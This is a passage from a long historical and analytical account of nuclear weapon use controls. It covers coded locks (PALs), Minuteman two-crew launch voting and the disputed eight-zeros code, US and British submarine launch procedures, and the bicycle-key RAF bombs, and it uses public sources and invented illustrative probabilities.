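Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of 100 weapons would survive an attack on the depots, and 70 would survive if units had scattered them. If the unlock code reaches 95% of the survivors, about 66 scattered weapons are usable. Dispersing locked weapons leaves more of them usable than keeping them in depots as long as the code reaches more than 57% of the survivors (40 ÷ 70). So a lock can increase both control and readiness, which the Joint Chiefs had doubted in 1961. It increases readiness only if leaders would refuse to disperse the weapons without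 locks. If they would disperse them anyway, the lock reduces readiness, because a genuine order can fail when the code doesn't arrive.

The same reasoning can lead a government to take more risks, as Sagan warned an organization may do when it feels safer. Kennedy had stopped sending weapons to allied forces until there was a plan for locks. Kristensen reports that the US stockpile in Europe later peaked at about 7,300 warheads in 1971. The locks weren't the only reason for that growth, but they removed one objection to it.

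### Longer codes and fewer tries

Published histories describe several generations of locks. They differ on some details, such as whether Category C was a separate type, and none lists a Category E.

| Lock | Digits | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | 3 to 5 | Mechanical |
| Category A | 4 | Electromechanical, for missiles; crews used a portable device to enter the code |
| Category B | 4 | For bombs; compatible with a controller in the cockpit; later models limited the number of tries |
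| Category C | 6 | Limited tries |
| Category D | 6 | Limited tries; accepts several codes, including ones for training and for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | 12 | Category D features; too many wrong codes disable the weapon |

Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, notes that the mechanical locks allowed unlimited tries, so they could only delay somebody who had enough time alone with the weapon. A limit on tries turns that delay into a fixed chance of failure. If the code is random and nobody repeats a guess, the chance of guessing it is

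number of tries ÷ number of possible codes

The real limits on the number of tries aren't public, so this example uses ten. Ten tries have a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit code, a 1 in 100,000 chance with six digits, and a 1 in 100 billion chance with twelve.

These figures hold only if the digits are random. If an officer picked a day and month as a four-digit code, there would be only 366 possibilities, and ten guesses would succeed about 1 time in 37. In a more extreme case, the Air Force is said to have set the unlock codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, though this is disputed.

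An honest operator needs some spare tries. Someone who gets each digit wrong 1 time in 100 will enter a four-digit code incorrectly about 4% of the time and a twelve-digit code about 11% of the time. For the twelve-digit code, allowing two tries reduces the rate of blocked genuine orders from 11% to 1.3%, and allowing ten reduces it to less than one in a billion. A limit of ten therefore makes guessing much harder while almost never locking out a careful operator who makes occasional slips. Spare tries don't help if headquarters sends the wrong code, because every try will fail, and the later locks could leave the weapon disabled.

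Category D added group codes. A lock could accept any of six unlock codes, so a president could approve a limited strike with a single message that unlocked one group of weapons and left others in the region locked. Accepting six codes slightly weakens the lock, because it makes a guess six times as likely to be right. Ten guesses at a six-digit code would then succeed about 1 time in 17,000 instead of 1 in 100,000.

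Training codes let crews practice the procedure without unlocking a weapon. Disabling codes address Wiesner's hardest case, in which a base is about to fall and its defenders can't move the weapons. Commanders need a rule for when to use them, since disabling a weapon too early deprives their own side of it.

### Misuse and accidents

Elliott distinguishes control features, which guard against deliberate misuse, from safety features, which guard against accidents. Officials in 1961 often discussed the two together. Less than a month before Stern briefed Acheson, a B-52 had broken up over North Carolina. As one of its bombs fell, lanyards pulled some of the safety devices into the armed position. Stern described an accidental launch of a Nike-Hercules air defense missile, which happened to be carrying a conventional warhead. Pender's memo shows that Stern expected his interlock to reduce the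 risk of accidents as well as misuse.

Accidents and theft need different solutions. For accidents, engineers can burn, drop and crush test units, estimate how often each part fails, and choose a target. The American target is less than one chance in a million of a nuclear detonation in an accident. A similar figure for theft would mean much less, because a thief can study the weapon for its weakest point and try something that no test covered.

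Modern weapons have parts called weaklinks that are meant to fail early in a fire, leaving the weapon unable to detonate. Switches called stronglinks keep electrical energy away from the detonators until they receive a specific signal. This signal has to differ from anything that damaged wiring or lightning might produce, but it doesn't have to be secret, unlike a PAL code, which may be an ordinary string of digits.

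Two stronglinks that each fail 1 time in 1,000 can meet the one-in-a-million target, but only if their failures are independent, a condition that also applies to a pair of launch officers. Elliott explains that designers therefore generally use two stronglinks of different construction. Some equipment helps prevent both accidental detonation and unauthorized use, but anyone judging a weapon should ask for separate evidence about each, because a bomb with a good PAL may still be unsafe in a fire, and one that survives fires safely may be easy to misuse.

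### Greece and Turkey, 1974

The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) made the PAL program one of the country's most urgent projects. But in July 1964, a month before Wiesner's estimated completion date, the Defense Department (1964) sent the White House a revised schedule with requirements running into 1966. The Defense Department's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) had already put off a decision about those missiles until a feasibility report was ready.

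The delay became alarming in July 1974, when Greece's military government backed a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey then invaded the island. Greece and Turkey were both NATO members and hosted American nuclear weapons. During the crisis, Defense Secretary Schlesinger learned that many tactical weapons, shorter-range weapons meant for battlefield use, still had no PALs.

The Defense Department's official history *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank* records that when Turkish troops landed in Cyprus, Schlesinger gave US European Command an order about aircraft in Greece and Turkey and surface-to-air missiles in Greece. Censors removed the details of the order. Schlesinger probably wanted nuclear weapons removed from the aircraft and missiles, since Kristensen reports that the United States took its bombs off Greek and Turkish alert aircraft and moved the warheads for Greek Nike-Hercules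 missiles into storage.

Schlesinger had also asked Thomas Reed, the Pentagon's director of command and control systems, whether Americans still controlled the weapons, and Reed reported that they did. At one air base, however, the host country's army wanted to come in and its air force wanted to keep the army out. The two commanders negotiated under a white flag while crews hurried the bombs back to bunkers, and both sides eventually went to dinner. This is Reed's own account, published decades later, but the official history shows that Schlesinger was worried enough to act.

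Another scare came in 1975, when the Turks began taking over American facilities after Congress cut off military aid to Turkey. According to a record published by the National Security Archive, Schlesinger suggested to President Ford that the United States could tell Turkey there had been a mistake and remove the weapons. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that "a couple of Turks" had wandered into what were apparently the storage areas. He said an American officer there who couldn't reach the outside world was free to start shooting, and that he wanted to tighten those instructions.

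In both years, officials concentrated on who possessed the weapons. Pender had raised this issue in 1961, when he distinguished custody (keeping people away from a weapon) from control over its use. He thought a lock could prevent an ally from using a captured bomb and would remove much of the reason to capture one, but couldn't prevent the capture. Even a locked bomb in the wrong hands would be a serious crisis, so PALs reduced the need for guards but didn't eliminate it.

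According to Kristensen, all US tactical weapons had PALs by the end of 1976. Peter Stein and Feaver wrote in a 1987 book that about half of the American weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks in 1981. Both claims can be true if Kristensen's count includes mechanical combination locks. Wiesner had proposed those locks as a stopgap for weapons that engineers couldn't easily refit, and some stayed in service for about a quarter of a century.

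### Who should hold the codes

A PAL makes control of a weapon depend on control of its code. Elliott points out that if one headquarters holds all the codes, destroying it or cutting its communications could make the whole stockpile unusable. But codes are more likely to leak if they are available further down the chain of command.

Suppose that each place holding a code has a 50% chance of surviving an attack and a 1% chance of leaking the code in a given year, and that these events are independent.

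| Arrangement | Code available after an attack | Code leaks within a year |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 50% | 1% |
| Five holders, any one enough | 97% | 5% |
| Ten holders, any one enough | 99.9% | 10% |
| Five holders of shares, any two needed | 81% | 0.1% |

Going from one holder to five nearly doubles the chance that the code survives, but going from five to ten adds only three percentage points and doubles the risk of a leak. In the last row, each holder has a share of the code under Shamir's scheme. This is better than a single holder on both measures, but the figures assume that any two survivors can reach each other, which may be difficult after a nuclear attack. There is no public information on whether the United States splits PAL codes this way.

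Attacks on different code holders are rarely independent, and neither are leaks. An enemy would try to destroy all the command posts at once, and a clerk who prepares the codes could leak every copy. Adding holders therefore helps less than one would expect from the table, and keeping them physically apart matters as much as their number.

Cotter wrote in 1987 that the American system gave high priority to surviving an attack. According to published accounts, the codes are fairly widely held, though not by the officers in charge of individual weapons. Pre-delegation, which authorizes commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, required some arrangement like this.

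Leaders can also change who holds the codes as a crisis develops. Wiesner's fallback, releasing the number to the custodian, is a form of conditional control. It is less likely to alarm an enemy than moving warheads out of storage, because a coded message looks like ordinary military traffic. However, once a custodian has read the number, leaders can revoke that access only by changing the code in the weapon.

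Wiesner also asked whether different weapons should have different codes. If 100 weapons share one code, headquarters can unlock them all with a single message, but one leak exposes all of them. With separate codes, a leak exposes only one weapon, but headquarters has to get 100 codes to the right places. A compromise is to give each group of weapons its own code.

### What is known about PALs today

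The biggest change the government has disclosed is in how it manages the codes. In November 2001 the US bombs in Europe began using the Code Management System, which Kristensen describes as nine pieces of software and five of hardware, with about 160,000 lines of code. It lets staff lock, unlock and recode weapons, and keeps the new codes encrypted until they reach the weapon. By early 2004 it had replaced the older code equipment throughout the US military. Faster recoding means a leaked code is useful for less time. But the system can also have software faults, which a combination lock can't. The Pentagon deployed one part of it early, in 1997, to deal with some Year 2000 problems.

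According to Elliott, the tactical B61 bombs in the 2005 stockpile, including the types in Europe, had Category F locks, and the bombs and cruise missiles carried by long-range bombers had Category D locks. He couldn't establish what locks the warheads on long-range missiles had, and for decades American missile submarines relied on procedures instead of PALs. Newer bombs have entered service since 2005. The locks' detailed designs remain secret, as do the number of tries they allow, who holds the codes and how often staff change them.

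The United States has tried to spread the use of coded locks without revealing its weapon designs. In the 1970s French scientists reportedly described their own work on locks to American colleagues, who told them when they were on the wrong track. When China asked for help in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because the answer might have revealed too much about American warheads. After 2001 Washington considered offering PALs to Pakistan but decided that the law didn't allow it. Pakistani officials also objected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for turning their weapons off. Pakistan is believed to have developed its own version.

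## Launching a Minuteman missile: unlock code, key turn and second vote

A coded lock can stop the people beside a weapon from using it. To launch a Minuteman missile, the United States also requires two officers in an underground launch control center to act together, and normally a second pair in another center must do the same. Each center has primary charge of ten missiles, and five centers make up a squadron. Any of the five can monitor and command all 50 of the squadron's missiles, so one crew can take over for another or stop it from launching.

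The detailed procedure is secret. The outline below comes from Air Force articles, museum pages, published safety rules and former crew members.

### From the alarm to the first vote

An alarm alerts the crew to an incoming order. In older centers, the message came over a loudspeaker. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the commander calling out the characters one at a time while the deputy verified and repeated each. The crew then checks the order's code against its sealed authenticator. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), both officers must authenticate the order before they begin to enable or launch missiles.

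A deputy adds a real check by comparing each character with a separate copy, because just repeating what the commander said confirms only that the words were audible.

The launch key is also locked away. Opening its container takes both officers' combinations, according to *Appendix 10.1 Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description* (Cannon, 2018), a retired Air Force sergeant's tour of a 1960s-style center.

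Next the crew enables the missiles, which will not respond to a launch command otherwise. Major Christopher Picinni, who managed launch codes at a Minuteman base, compared this step to cocking a single-action pistol in an interview with Wiese. The unlock code arrives in the order, and equipment in the center holds the rest of what the missile needs. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, an enthusiasts' history that admits to guessing at parts of the sequence, calls this arrangement "split-knowledge". With a similar aim, Air Force rules forbid any one person, courier team or installation team to have a combination of codes that would reveal how to enable or launch a weapon.

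Enabling also takes two people. According to Nuclear Companion, the console generates six random letters and shows three to each officer, who must type them in correctly. The safety rules don't mention letters, but they limit a "cooperative enable" display to one second and the entry to four seconds, so one officer would have little chance of completing both halves alone.

Cannon explains that for the first Minuteman missiles, the launch center sent each silo a continuous tone that kept the missile safe, and crews began a launch by switching the tone off. Under the later system, crews have to send a coded command.

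Finally, the officers turn their switches together, which casts one launch vote. In the older centers, the switches were 12 feet apart. Today the officers sit side by side and must turn the commander's key switch and three other switches at nearly the same moment, within two seconds according to Nuclear Companion, which takes four hands. In a California demonstration reported by the Albuquerque Journal, the crew confirmed each step aloud, and two people worked the switches in unison, each using both hands.

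### The second vote and the right to object

After one launch vote, the missile stays on hold until a second vote from another launch control center or an airborne command post starts the final countdown. Any other crew in the squadron can send an inhibit command, and a crew that sees signs of an unauthorized enable or launch command must immediately begin sending inhibit commands.

This check works only if someone is watching, so the safety rules normally require at least two centers to be able to monitor and inhibit every missile. If only one can, its crew must usually erase the launch codes from its control panel and keep only the inhibit code, and both officers must stay awake. The alternative is to lock the affected missiles in a safe position at the silo. Commanders can relax the rule about erasing codes when the force is at a higher state of readiness.

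Picinni said that several centers can override one that tries to inhibit an authorized launch, so an objection isn't a veto. If each of the five crews had an absolute veto and a 1% chance of wrongly using it, they would together block about 5% of valid orders (1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049). Public descriptions don't explain how the equipment weighs votes against objections, but if two crews can override a disloyal objector, two rogue crews may also be able to override a loyal one. An objection is therefore better protection against one rogue crew than against two acting together, though two would still need an unlock code from outside.

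Picinni's statement that "One crew can't launch by themselves" is a simplification. The safety rules require a "one-vote timer" to run for at least 30 minutes so that other centers have time to notice a lone launch command and inhibit it. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) set the same minimum for most missiles but six hours for one version of the ground equipment. According to Nuclear Companion, the launch goes ahead if the timer runs out with no second vote and no objection. This is meant to let the last surviving crew carry out an order after an attack has destroyed the other four centers. A reader who appears to have experience with the equipment commented on the Nuclear Companion article that the real procedure is more complicated.

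Once the timer runs out, silence from the other crews counts as consent to launch. Under the Positive Control rule, bomber crews that heard nothing had to turn back. After a nuclear attack, silence from the other centers probably means that their crews are dead, but on an ordinary day it could mean that they haven't noticed.

Picinni said an aircraft could launch the missiles even if every crew on duty were compromised. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* explains that the missiles would still need a valid launch code from somebody outside. A magazine article had made this backup seem almost automatic by reporting that crews must answer a prompt every six hours and that, if they miss it by ten minutes, the missiles start monitoring for a command from an aircraft. Robert Hopkins, a retired Air Force pilot quoted by The War Zone, said that any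 other center can answer the prompt, and that a missed one leads to further inquiries, not a launch. Crews also keep aircraft locked out until emergency procedures authorize access. If no center can keep aircraft locked out, the missile has to be made safe by hand.

### Why two votes out of five

The voting rule demands agreement between crews, but doesn't depend on any particular crew. If each of five crews votes with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least two votes is

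P = 1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴

The second term removes the case in which nobody votes, and the third removes the five cases in which exactly one crew does. If each crew carries out a valid order with probability 0.9, the result is

1 − 0.00001 − 0.00045 = 0.99954

or 99.95%. Now suppose there is no valid order, but something tempts or misleads the crews, and each would vote to launch with probability 0.001. There are ten possible pairs of crews, so the chance that at least two vote is about 10 × 0.001², or 1 in 100,000. If a single vote were enough, it would be about 1 in 200.

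| Votes needed out of five | Valid order succeeds | Launch without a valid order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 1 in 200 |
| 2 | 99.95% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 99.1% | 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 91.9% | 1 in 200 billion |
| 5 | 59.0% | 1 in a million billion |

Requiring two votes instead of one makes an unauthorized launch about 500 times less likely and blocks fewer than one valid order in 2,000. A third vote would block almost one more valid order in 100 while reducing a risk that is already small. By the condition for adding a step, the second vote is worthwhile if the expected harm from unchecked unauthorized attempts is at least 9% of the expected harm if every genuine order failed. A third vote is worthwhile only if the harm from unauthorized attempts is at least about 800 times the harm from failed orders. The probabilities are invented, and different ones would change these thresholds.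 According to the Nautilus Institute, the military tests the launch system regularly but keeps the performance figures classified.

An attack that disables launch centers makes a valid order less likely to succeed. The success rate is 99.6% with four centers left, 97% with three and 81% with two. A single remaining center could not launch without the one-vote timer or an aircraft.

The timer adds little risk as long as enough crews are watching. Suppose each of the other crews has a 1 in 10 chance of failing to stop a lone unauthorized vote in time. With four others watching, the chance that they all fail is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that the timer leads to an unauthorized launch is about 1 in 2 million. With only two centers working, just one crew can stop the other's vote, and the chance of an unauthorized launch through the timer rises to 1 in 5,000. The chance that both crews would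 vote without orders is only 1 in a million, so the timer would be the main danger. This helps explain why the rules restrict a squadron that is down to one working center.

All these figures assume that crews fail independently. If a cause common to all five crews, such as a convincing false order, accounts for 1% of each crew's chance of voting without a valid order, the chance of an unauthorized launch doubles to about 1 in 50,000. If it accounts for 10%, the chance is about 1 in 9,000. Common failures can also stop valid orders from being carried out. If one valid order in 100 reaches none of the crews, the success rate drops to just under 99%, and adding crews can't restore it.

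Votes also can't protect against a fault in the silo. Blair (2015) quotes a 1962 crew manual, from when Minuteman was new, about an alarm that meant roughly half the conditions for a launch had been met and one more error or malfunction could start a countdown. The crew could hold this off for about two hours and forty minutes by recalibrating the missile. After that, Blair writes, the only recourse was to park a truck on the silo lid and hope the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid blew open.

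### The eight zeros

For the first 15 years of the Minuteman force, the unlock code may have been no barrier to a launch. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) recounts a conversation with Robert McNamara, who said he had personally made sure that the missiles got special locks. Blair, a launch officer in the early 1970s, told him that the locks were there but everyone knew the combination, which Strategic Air Command had set to eight zeros. McNamara replied that he was "absolutely shocked and outraged". Blair's launch checklist had told crews to make sure that nobody had accidentally dialed in any other digit. According to Blair, the command was much more worried that the locks would interfere with a wartime order than that somebody would launch without one.

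Kennedy's 1962 order for coded locks didn't cover missiles in American silos, so this didn't defy the order. Retellings often say it did, including Commonplace Facts' *The Nuclear Launch Code* (2020).

The story spread widely in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked whether it was true. The military's answer became public in January 2014. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* quotes the military as saying that a "code consisting of eight zeros has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile. Blair quotes the same sentence with the words "enable or launch". According to Commonplace Facts, the military also explained that enabling and launching are separate processes and that the codes are not stored in the launch centers.

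Blair replied in March 2015 with passages from two technical manuals. Under the 1973 manual, crews were to keep eight code switches on the enable panel at 00000000 "under normal conditions". To enable the missiles during a launch, a crew member turned a separate switch 45 degrees, and the checklist had no step for entering a code. The 1978 manual gave a different normal setting, P7 repeated six times. Its checklist added a step in which a crew member inserted an unlock code before turning the switch. Blair said this was the first mention of unlock codes in a series of manuals going back to 1962. He accused the Air Force of showing Congress the newer panel without mentioning that it had replaced an older one.

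Read literally, the Air Force's sentence denies only that eight zeros were ever the code that enabled a missile. It does not address the much more important question of whether crews before 1977 needed any code from outside. The denial and Blair's account of the procedure could both be true. According to the 1973 manual, turning the enable switch made a "secure code" available to the equipment that sent the enable command. If the panel already held that code, the zeros may have been only the neutral position of the dials. The missile would then have received a secret code that the crew could send at any time.

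Blair's evidence has limits too. The phrase "under normal conditions" describes the peacetime setting, so it doesn't prove that the dials stayed at zero during a launch. For that he relies on the missing checklist step and on his own and other former crew members' memories. The two manuals also cover different missiles, Minuteman II in 1973 and Minuteman III in 1978, so comparing them doesn't reliably show how one system changed. His account also shifted somewhat, since in 2004 he wrote that existing locks "were activated" in 1977, but in 2015 he described new panels replacing old ones.

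A commenter on the Nuclear Companion article objects that the code could never have been eight zeros because the panel had only six dials. The 1978 panel did have six, but Blair's picture from the 1973 manual shows eight.

Blair is probably right about the main point, because Strategic Air Command's own history supports it. The claim that 00000000 was "the code" is less certain. Even on his account, a launch took two officers in one center and, normally, two in another, but those four needed nothing from higher command except the order itself.

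### How a code let one officer sleep

In 1977 Strategic Air Command removed that independent ability to launch, under a program called Rivet Save. According to the command's declassified history for that year, which Blair quotes, the command took the enable code out of the launch centers and installed a remodeled panel that could enable missiles only after the crew received the unlock code in a launch order. The stated purpose was to prevent an unauthorized launch "while one crewmember slept".

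The Air Force let officers sleep on shift to save on staff. Crews had been serving tours of 36 or 40 hours, working underground for eight or twelve hours at a time and resting upstairs while another crew took over. According to the National Park Service, crews from Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota switched to a single 24-hour shift in July 1977. Craig Manson, a former missileer, welcomed the change because the old schedule had been "really draining". Rivet Save cut the number of crew members by a third and ended the need for a second crew on site, according to Nuclear Companion.

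The command activated the locks largely because it wanted to employ fewer people, according to its history, though they also gave it a stronger safeguard against unauthorized launch. Blair accepted this explanation in his 2015 reply. His 2004 essay had suggested a different cause by describing the activation right after a 1977 article he co-wrote about the danger of terrorists seizing launch centers. He had been campaigning for working locks since he left the Air Force in 1974.

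Blair also says crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in violation of the two-person rule. If so, Rivet Save officially permitted an existing practice and added a technical safeguard to compensate for it. That is better than leaving the practice hidden, as long as the safeguard does what the sleeping officer was supposed to do.

An officer who is awake alone can't enable a missile, because the necessary unlock code isn't in the launch center. But the code doesn't reveal tampering or unauthorized commands from another center. Under certain conditions, Air Force rules therefore require both officers to be awake and able to detect an unauthorized act. These conditions include an open authenticator container, a suspected code compromise, a broken seal on critical equipment, an unsecured blast door and most visits by outsiders. The 1996 and 2023 lists are nearly the same. At other times,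 a single officer may be responsible for spotting a lone vote from another center before the timer runs out.

After Rivet Save, four disloyal officers in two centers could no longer launch a missile without help from someone with access to the command centers' codes.

### What the 1990s console automated

By the 1980s, the two officers in a launch center had a great deal of added equipment to manage. In a 1987 requirement quoted by Nuclear Companion, the Air Force warned of "task saturation" and mistakes in a crisis. This led to a new console called REACT (Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting), which the Air Force installed in 50 centers in the mid-1990s. The program's estimated cost was about $640 million.

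In the old layout, messages arrived over several communications systems and printed out on three racks. REACT collects them, removes duplicates and displays them on a screen. It also puts nearly all the controls within reach of two seated officers and makes changing the missiles' targets faster. A former crew commander from Minot complained in a comment on the article that the old layout was quicker and gave him a better picture of what was happening. He also disputed the article's claim that crews had to leave their seats to fetch messages, saying his crew hadn't needed to.

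The crew still decodes and authenticates the order by hand, using materials from a safe with two locks. The officers also enter the unlock code and turn the switches themselves. The U.S. Air Force's 1996 rules, revised to include REACT, kept the requirement that both officers authenticate the order before enabling or launching. Another former crew commander pointed out that the computer that handles messages has no electronic link that would let it start or inhibit a launch. Someone therefore has to read the order on one system and act on it with another.

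Moving the officers side by side removed the simplest safeguard in the room, the twelve feet between them that had kept one person from turning both keys. The new design relies on the four switches and the split letters instead. Each officer can now see more of what the other is doing, which should make a wrong act easier to catch. It may also make them less independent, since each can more easily copy the other.

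The Air Force has recently automated the annual change of launch codes. Maintenance teams used to drive to every silo to install new codes by hand, which took about three weeks for each missile wing. Two missileers can now do this from a launch center in one eight-hour alert, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Missile wings conduct remote code change with ICU II*. Noffsinger (2024), in *20AF completes first NAF-wide Remote Code Change*, reports that crews changed the codes for the whole Minuteman force this way for the first time in 2024. The method avoids visits to 450 silos and reduces the time silos stand open by 1,800 hours a year.

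Opening fewer silos leaves fewer chances to tamper with a missile. But a command over the network can now change the codes, which used to require a person at each silo. The safety rules reflect this new risk. In 1996 they required crews to send a halt command if they saw signs of certain unauthorized changes to a missile's targets. The U.S. Air Force's current rules require the same response to an unauthorized change of codes or keys.

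## Controls without remote codes: submarine crews and separated warheads

In 1977 Minuteman crews lost the ability to launch without a code from outside. American missile submarines kept that ability for another two decades, and British submarines still have it. Both navies instead required several people on board to agree to a launch. China, India and Pakistan have mostly stored warheads away from the missiles or aircraft that would carry them, so a missile crew normally had no warhead to launch.

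### Why the US Navy did without locks

Kennedy ordered coded locks (PALs) in 1962 largely for weapons that an ally or an enemy might seize. A submarine at sea has no foreign custodians on board, and an enemy is far more likely to sink it than to capture it. Some Navy weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, had PALs, but the Navy used the locks only ashore.

The other reason was that a launch code might not reach a submarine in wartime. Submerged submarines are hard to reach by radio, and an enemy would probably attack the transmitters early in a war. If the missiles needed a code that never arrived, the part of the arsenal most likely to survive an attack would be useless.

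John Weinstein, a Navy official, weakened this argument in the late 1980s. In an article for the Naval Submarine League, he dismissed worries about submarine communications as a myth and reported that submarines on alert had kept almost unbroken contact for two decades. If messages were that reliable, requiring a code would have added little risk of blocking an authorized launch. But the record came from peacetime, and Weinstein was arguing against cutting submarine missiles in favor of land-based ones, so he had a reason to be optimistic.

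### Who held the keys

Weinstein also summarized a 1986 Navy memo on how a submarine's officers divided control of a launch.

| Step | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Checking the launch message | A two-person team; the captain and the executive officer (second-in-command) also checked it |
| Unlocking the missile fire control system | A two-person team |
| Unlocking the launcher system | The captain |
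| Using the firing key | The weapons officer |
| Giving the crew permission to launch | The captain and the executive officer, separately |

The captain could also stop the launch at any point. A captain who invented an order would have had to get it past several people whose job was to check it independently.

Published accounts disagree about how many people a launch takes. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, list four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. But they add that the captain and the executive officer must each enter a combination to open the double safe holding the sealed authenticator and a firing key, which makes at least five. Other sailors have to bring the submarine to launch depth and prepare the missiles. Sagalyn (2015), in *This is the trigger that could launch a nuclear war*, describes a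 drill aboard the USS Pennsylvania in which the weapons officer held a black trigger shaped like a joystick, whereas the trigger for real launches is red.

According to the 1986 memo, these measures prevented launch by any individual "or group of individuals". That was too strong, because the people on board had everything they needed between them. Suppose a launch required the captain and three other officers, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to launch without orders. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all four were willing would be

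0.001⁴ = 1 in a trillion

But the other three work for the captain. If a captain who wanted to launch could persuade or deceive each of them 1 time in 10, the chance would be

0.001 × 0.1³ = 1 in a million

The numbers are invented, but they show how much the protection depends on officers being willing to contradict their captain. A code held ashore would prevent a launch even if the whole crew agreed to launch.

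Unlike a code, the crew can question a strange order. Officers on a hidden submarine are under less pressure than missile silo crews to fire before their weapons are destroyed, so they may have time to ask. According to Lewis and Tertrais, at least one captain said he would insist on confirmation and a justification for a launch in peacetime.

### The code arrives in the 1990s

At the end of the Cold War, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up a committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to look for weaknesses in nuclear safeguards. The government has released only part of the committee's 1992 report. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit group, describes that part in its *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). The committee considered coded control devices for all nuclear weapons at sea and recommended a device that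 would make a submarine launch depend on a message from outside the vessel.

In 1994, a Pentagon review recommended such devices for every US nuclear system by 1997, along with better locks for Minuteman missiles and B-52 bombers (U.S. Department of Defense, *Secretary of Defense Press Release, September 22, 1994*). The Navy finished equipping its missile submarines with the devices in 1996 or 1997, according to NTI.

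Submarine crews were no less trustworthy than before, but the 1992 report said that the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared. An attack was therefore less likely to cut submarines off from every command post, and a code was less likely to block a genuine order than it would have been ten years earlier. But if no command post or aircraft survives to send the code, an American submarine still can't launch its missiles, unless there is a fallback that the government hasn't disclosed.

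The committee also studied devices that could destroy a missile after launch. Its staff worked out five options, including one that would have involved a second country. Such a device could stop a missile launched by mistake, but an enemy who learned how to trigger it could also stop a genuine strike. NTI found little public information about what the committee recommended or what the Pentagon did.

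### Why Britain still has no outside code

British submarines carry the same Trident missiles as American ones. Hansard (1995) records that Lord Kennet asked whether Britain's would have coded control devices too, and whether Britain alone would control them. The government replied that it didn't discuss such arrangements in detail, but that the deterrent was fully independent.

In 2007 the Ministry of Defence said that PAL-type safeguards were "not relevant" because so many people had to act together on a submarine, according to Lewis and Tertrais. In *United Kingdom* (2019), Gower, a retired rear admiral who worked on British nuclear command from 2008 to 2014, instead attributes the lack of PALs to the country's "last resort" policy. Under this policy, a submarine must be able to retaliate even if an attack has destroyed the government and its communications, so each one sails with all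 the information it needs to launch.

Gower's reason is stronger than the ministry's because it explains why the two countries made different choices. Britain is small enough for one attack to destroy everyone who could send a code, while the United States has command posts and aircraft spread across a continent. The ministry's reason doesn't explain the difference, since an American launch also needed several people and the United States still added a code.

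In British procedure, according to Gower, two specially cleared operators handle the order at every stage after it leaves the prime minister. On the submarine, two officers authenticate it, and neither can be the captain. They use two separate sets of cryptographic material, which must match the sets used by the officers with the prime minister. Lewis and Tertrais identify the two submarine officers as the executive officer and the weapons systems officer. The captain and the executive officer then open a safe that contains codes and the firing trigger. Because the executive officer helps both to authenticate the order and to open the safe, the two steps aren't completely independent.

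The Japan Times (2025) reported that in March 2025 the crew of HMS Vanguard ran a launch drill for Prime Minister Keir Starmer and showed him where they kept the launch key. Gower says that firing drills ordered from Britain use separate encryption and dummy information so that nobody can mistake a drill for a real order.

British missiles have had no targets loaded in peacetime since 1994, and they are normally at several days' notice to fire. These are readiness policies rather than safeguards. The prime minister can shorten the notice secretly, and each submarine spends part of its patrol practicing at very high readiness.

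### Letters in the safe

Each new British prime minister writes a letter telling submarine captains what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. According to an expert quoted by RUSI, a London defense institute, the prime minister writes out four copies, one for each submarine's safe. Past options have included retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the captain and placing the submarine under an ally's command. Only the prime minister who wrote the letter knows what it says, so an enemy can't count on escaping retaliation even if the letter forbids it.

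The crew is already able to launch, and the letter may give the captain the authority to do so. The main safeguard against opening the letter too early is a long series of checks that the captain must complete after concluding that Britain may have been devastated. Gower doesn't describe the checks, but the captain has to use them to tell whether the country has been destroyed or the radio has failed, without much outside help.

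A letter, like Eisenhower's advance instructions to his commanders, can be wrong for the crisis that happens. A prime minister writes it soon after taking office, possibly years before anyone opens it, and without knowing who the enemy will be. To reduce Britain's reliance on the letters, the prime minister can secretly appoint deputies who could order a launch if the prime minister were dead.

Closer nuclear cooperation with France hasn't changed who gives the order to launch British weapons. After the two countries issued a joint declaration in July 2025, a minister told Parliament that the prime minister still had sole control of them, UK Defence Journal reported.

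### The bicycle key

Britain's air-dropped bombs had a much simpler control. Smith (2007), in *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, recounts a BBC report that the Royal Air Force armed its bombs with a small metal key, like a bicycle lock key, until 1998. The ministry's 2007 statement about PALs followed the same BBC investigation.

The key was probably never meant to be the main barrier. In *WE177*, a discussion on a pilots' website, an anonymous contributor says that the WE177 bomb had one set of keys, that a no-lone zone protected it, and that detailed rules governed each transfer of custody from the store to the aircrew. This is weak evidence, but it fits the two-person practices of other nuclear forces. Britain owned both the bomb and the aircraft, so it did not need a second country's key.

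A local key protects a weapon only while its guards are loyal and can hold the base, since attackers who overran the base or guards who turned disloyal might get the key along with the bomb. Britain dismantled its last air-dropped bombs in 1998, according to the Arms Control Association. Its planned F-35A fighters would carry American bombs with coded locks.

### Keeping the warhead somewhere else

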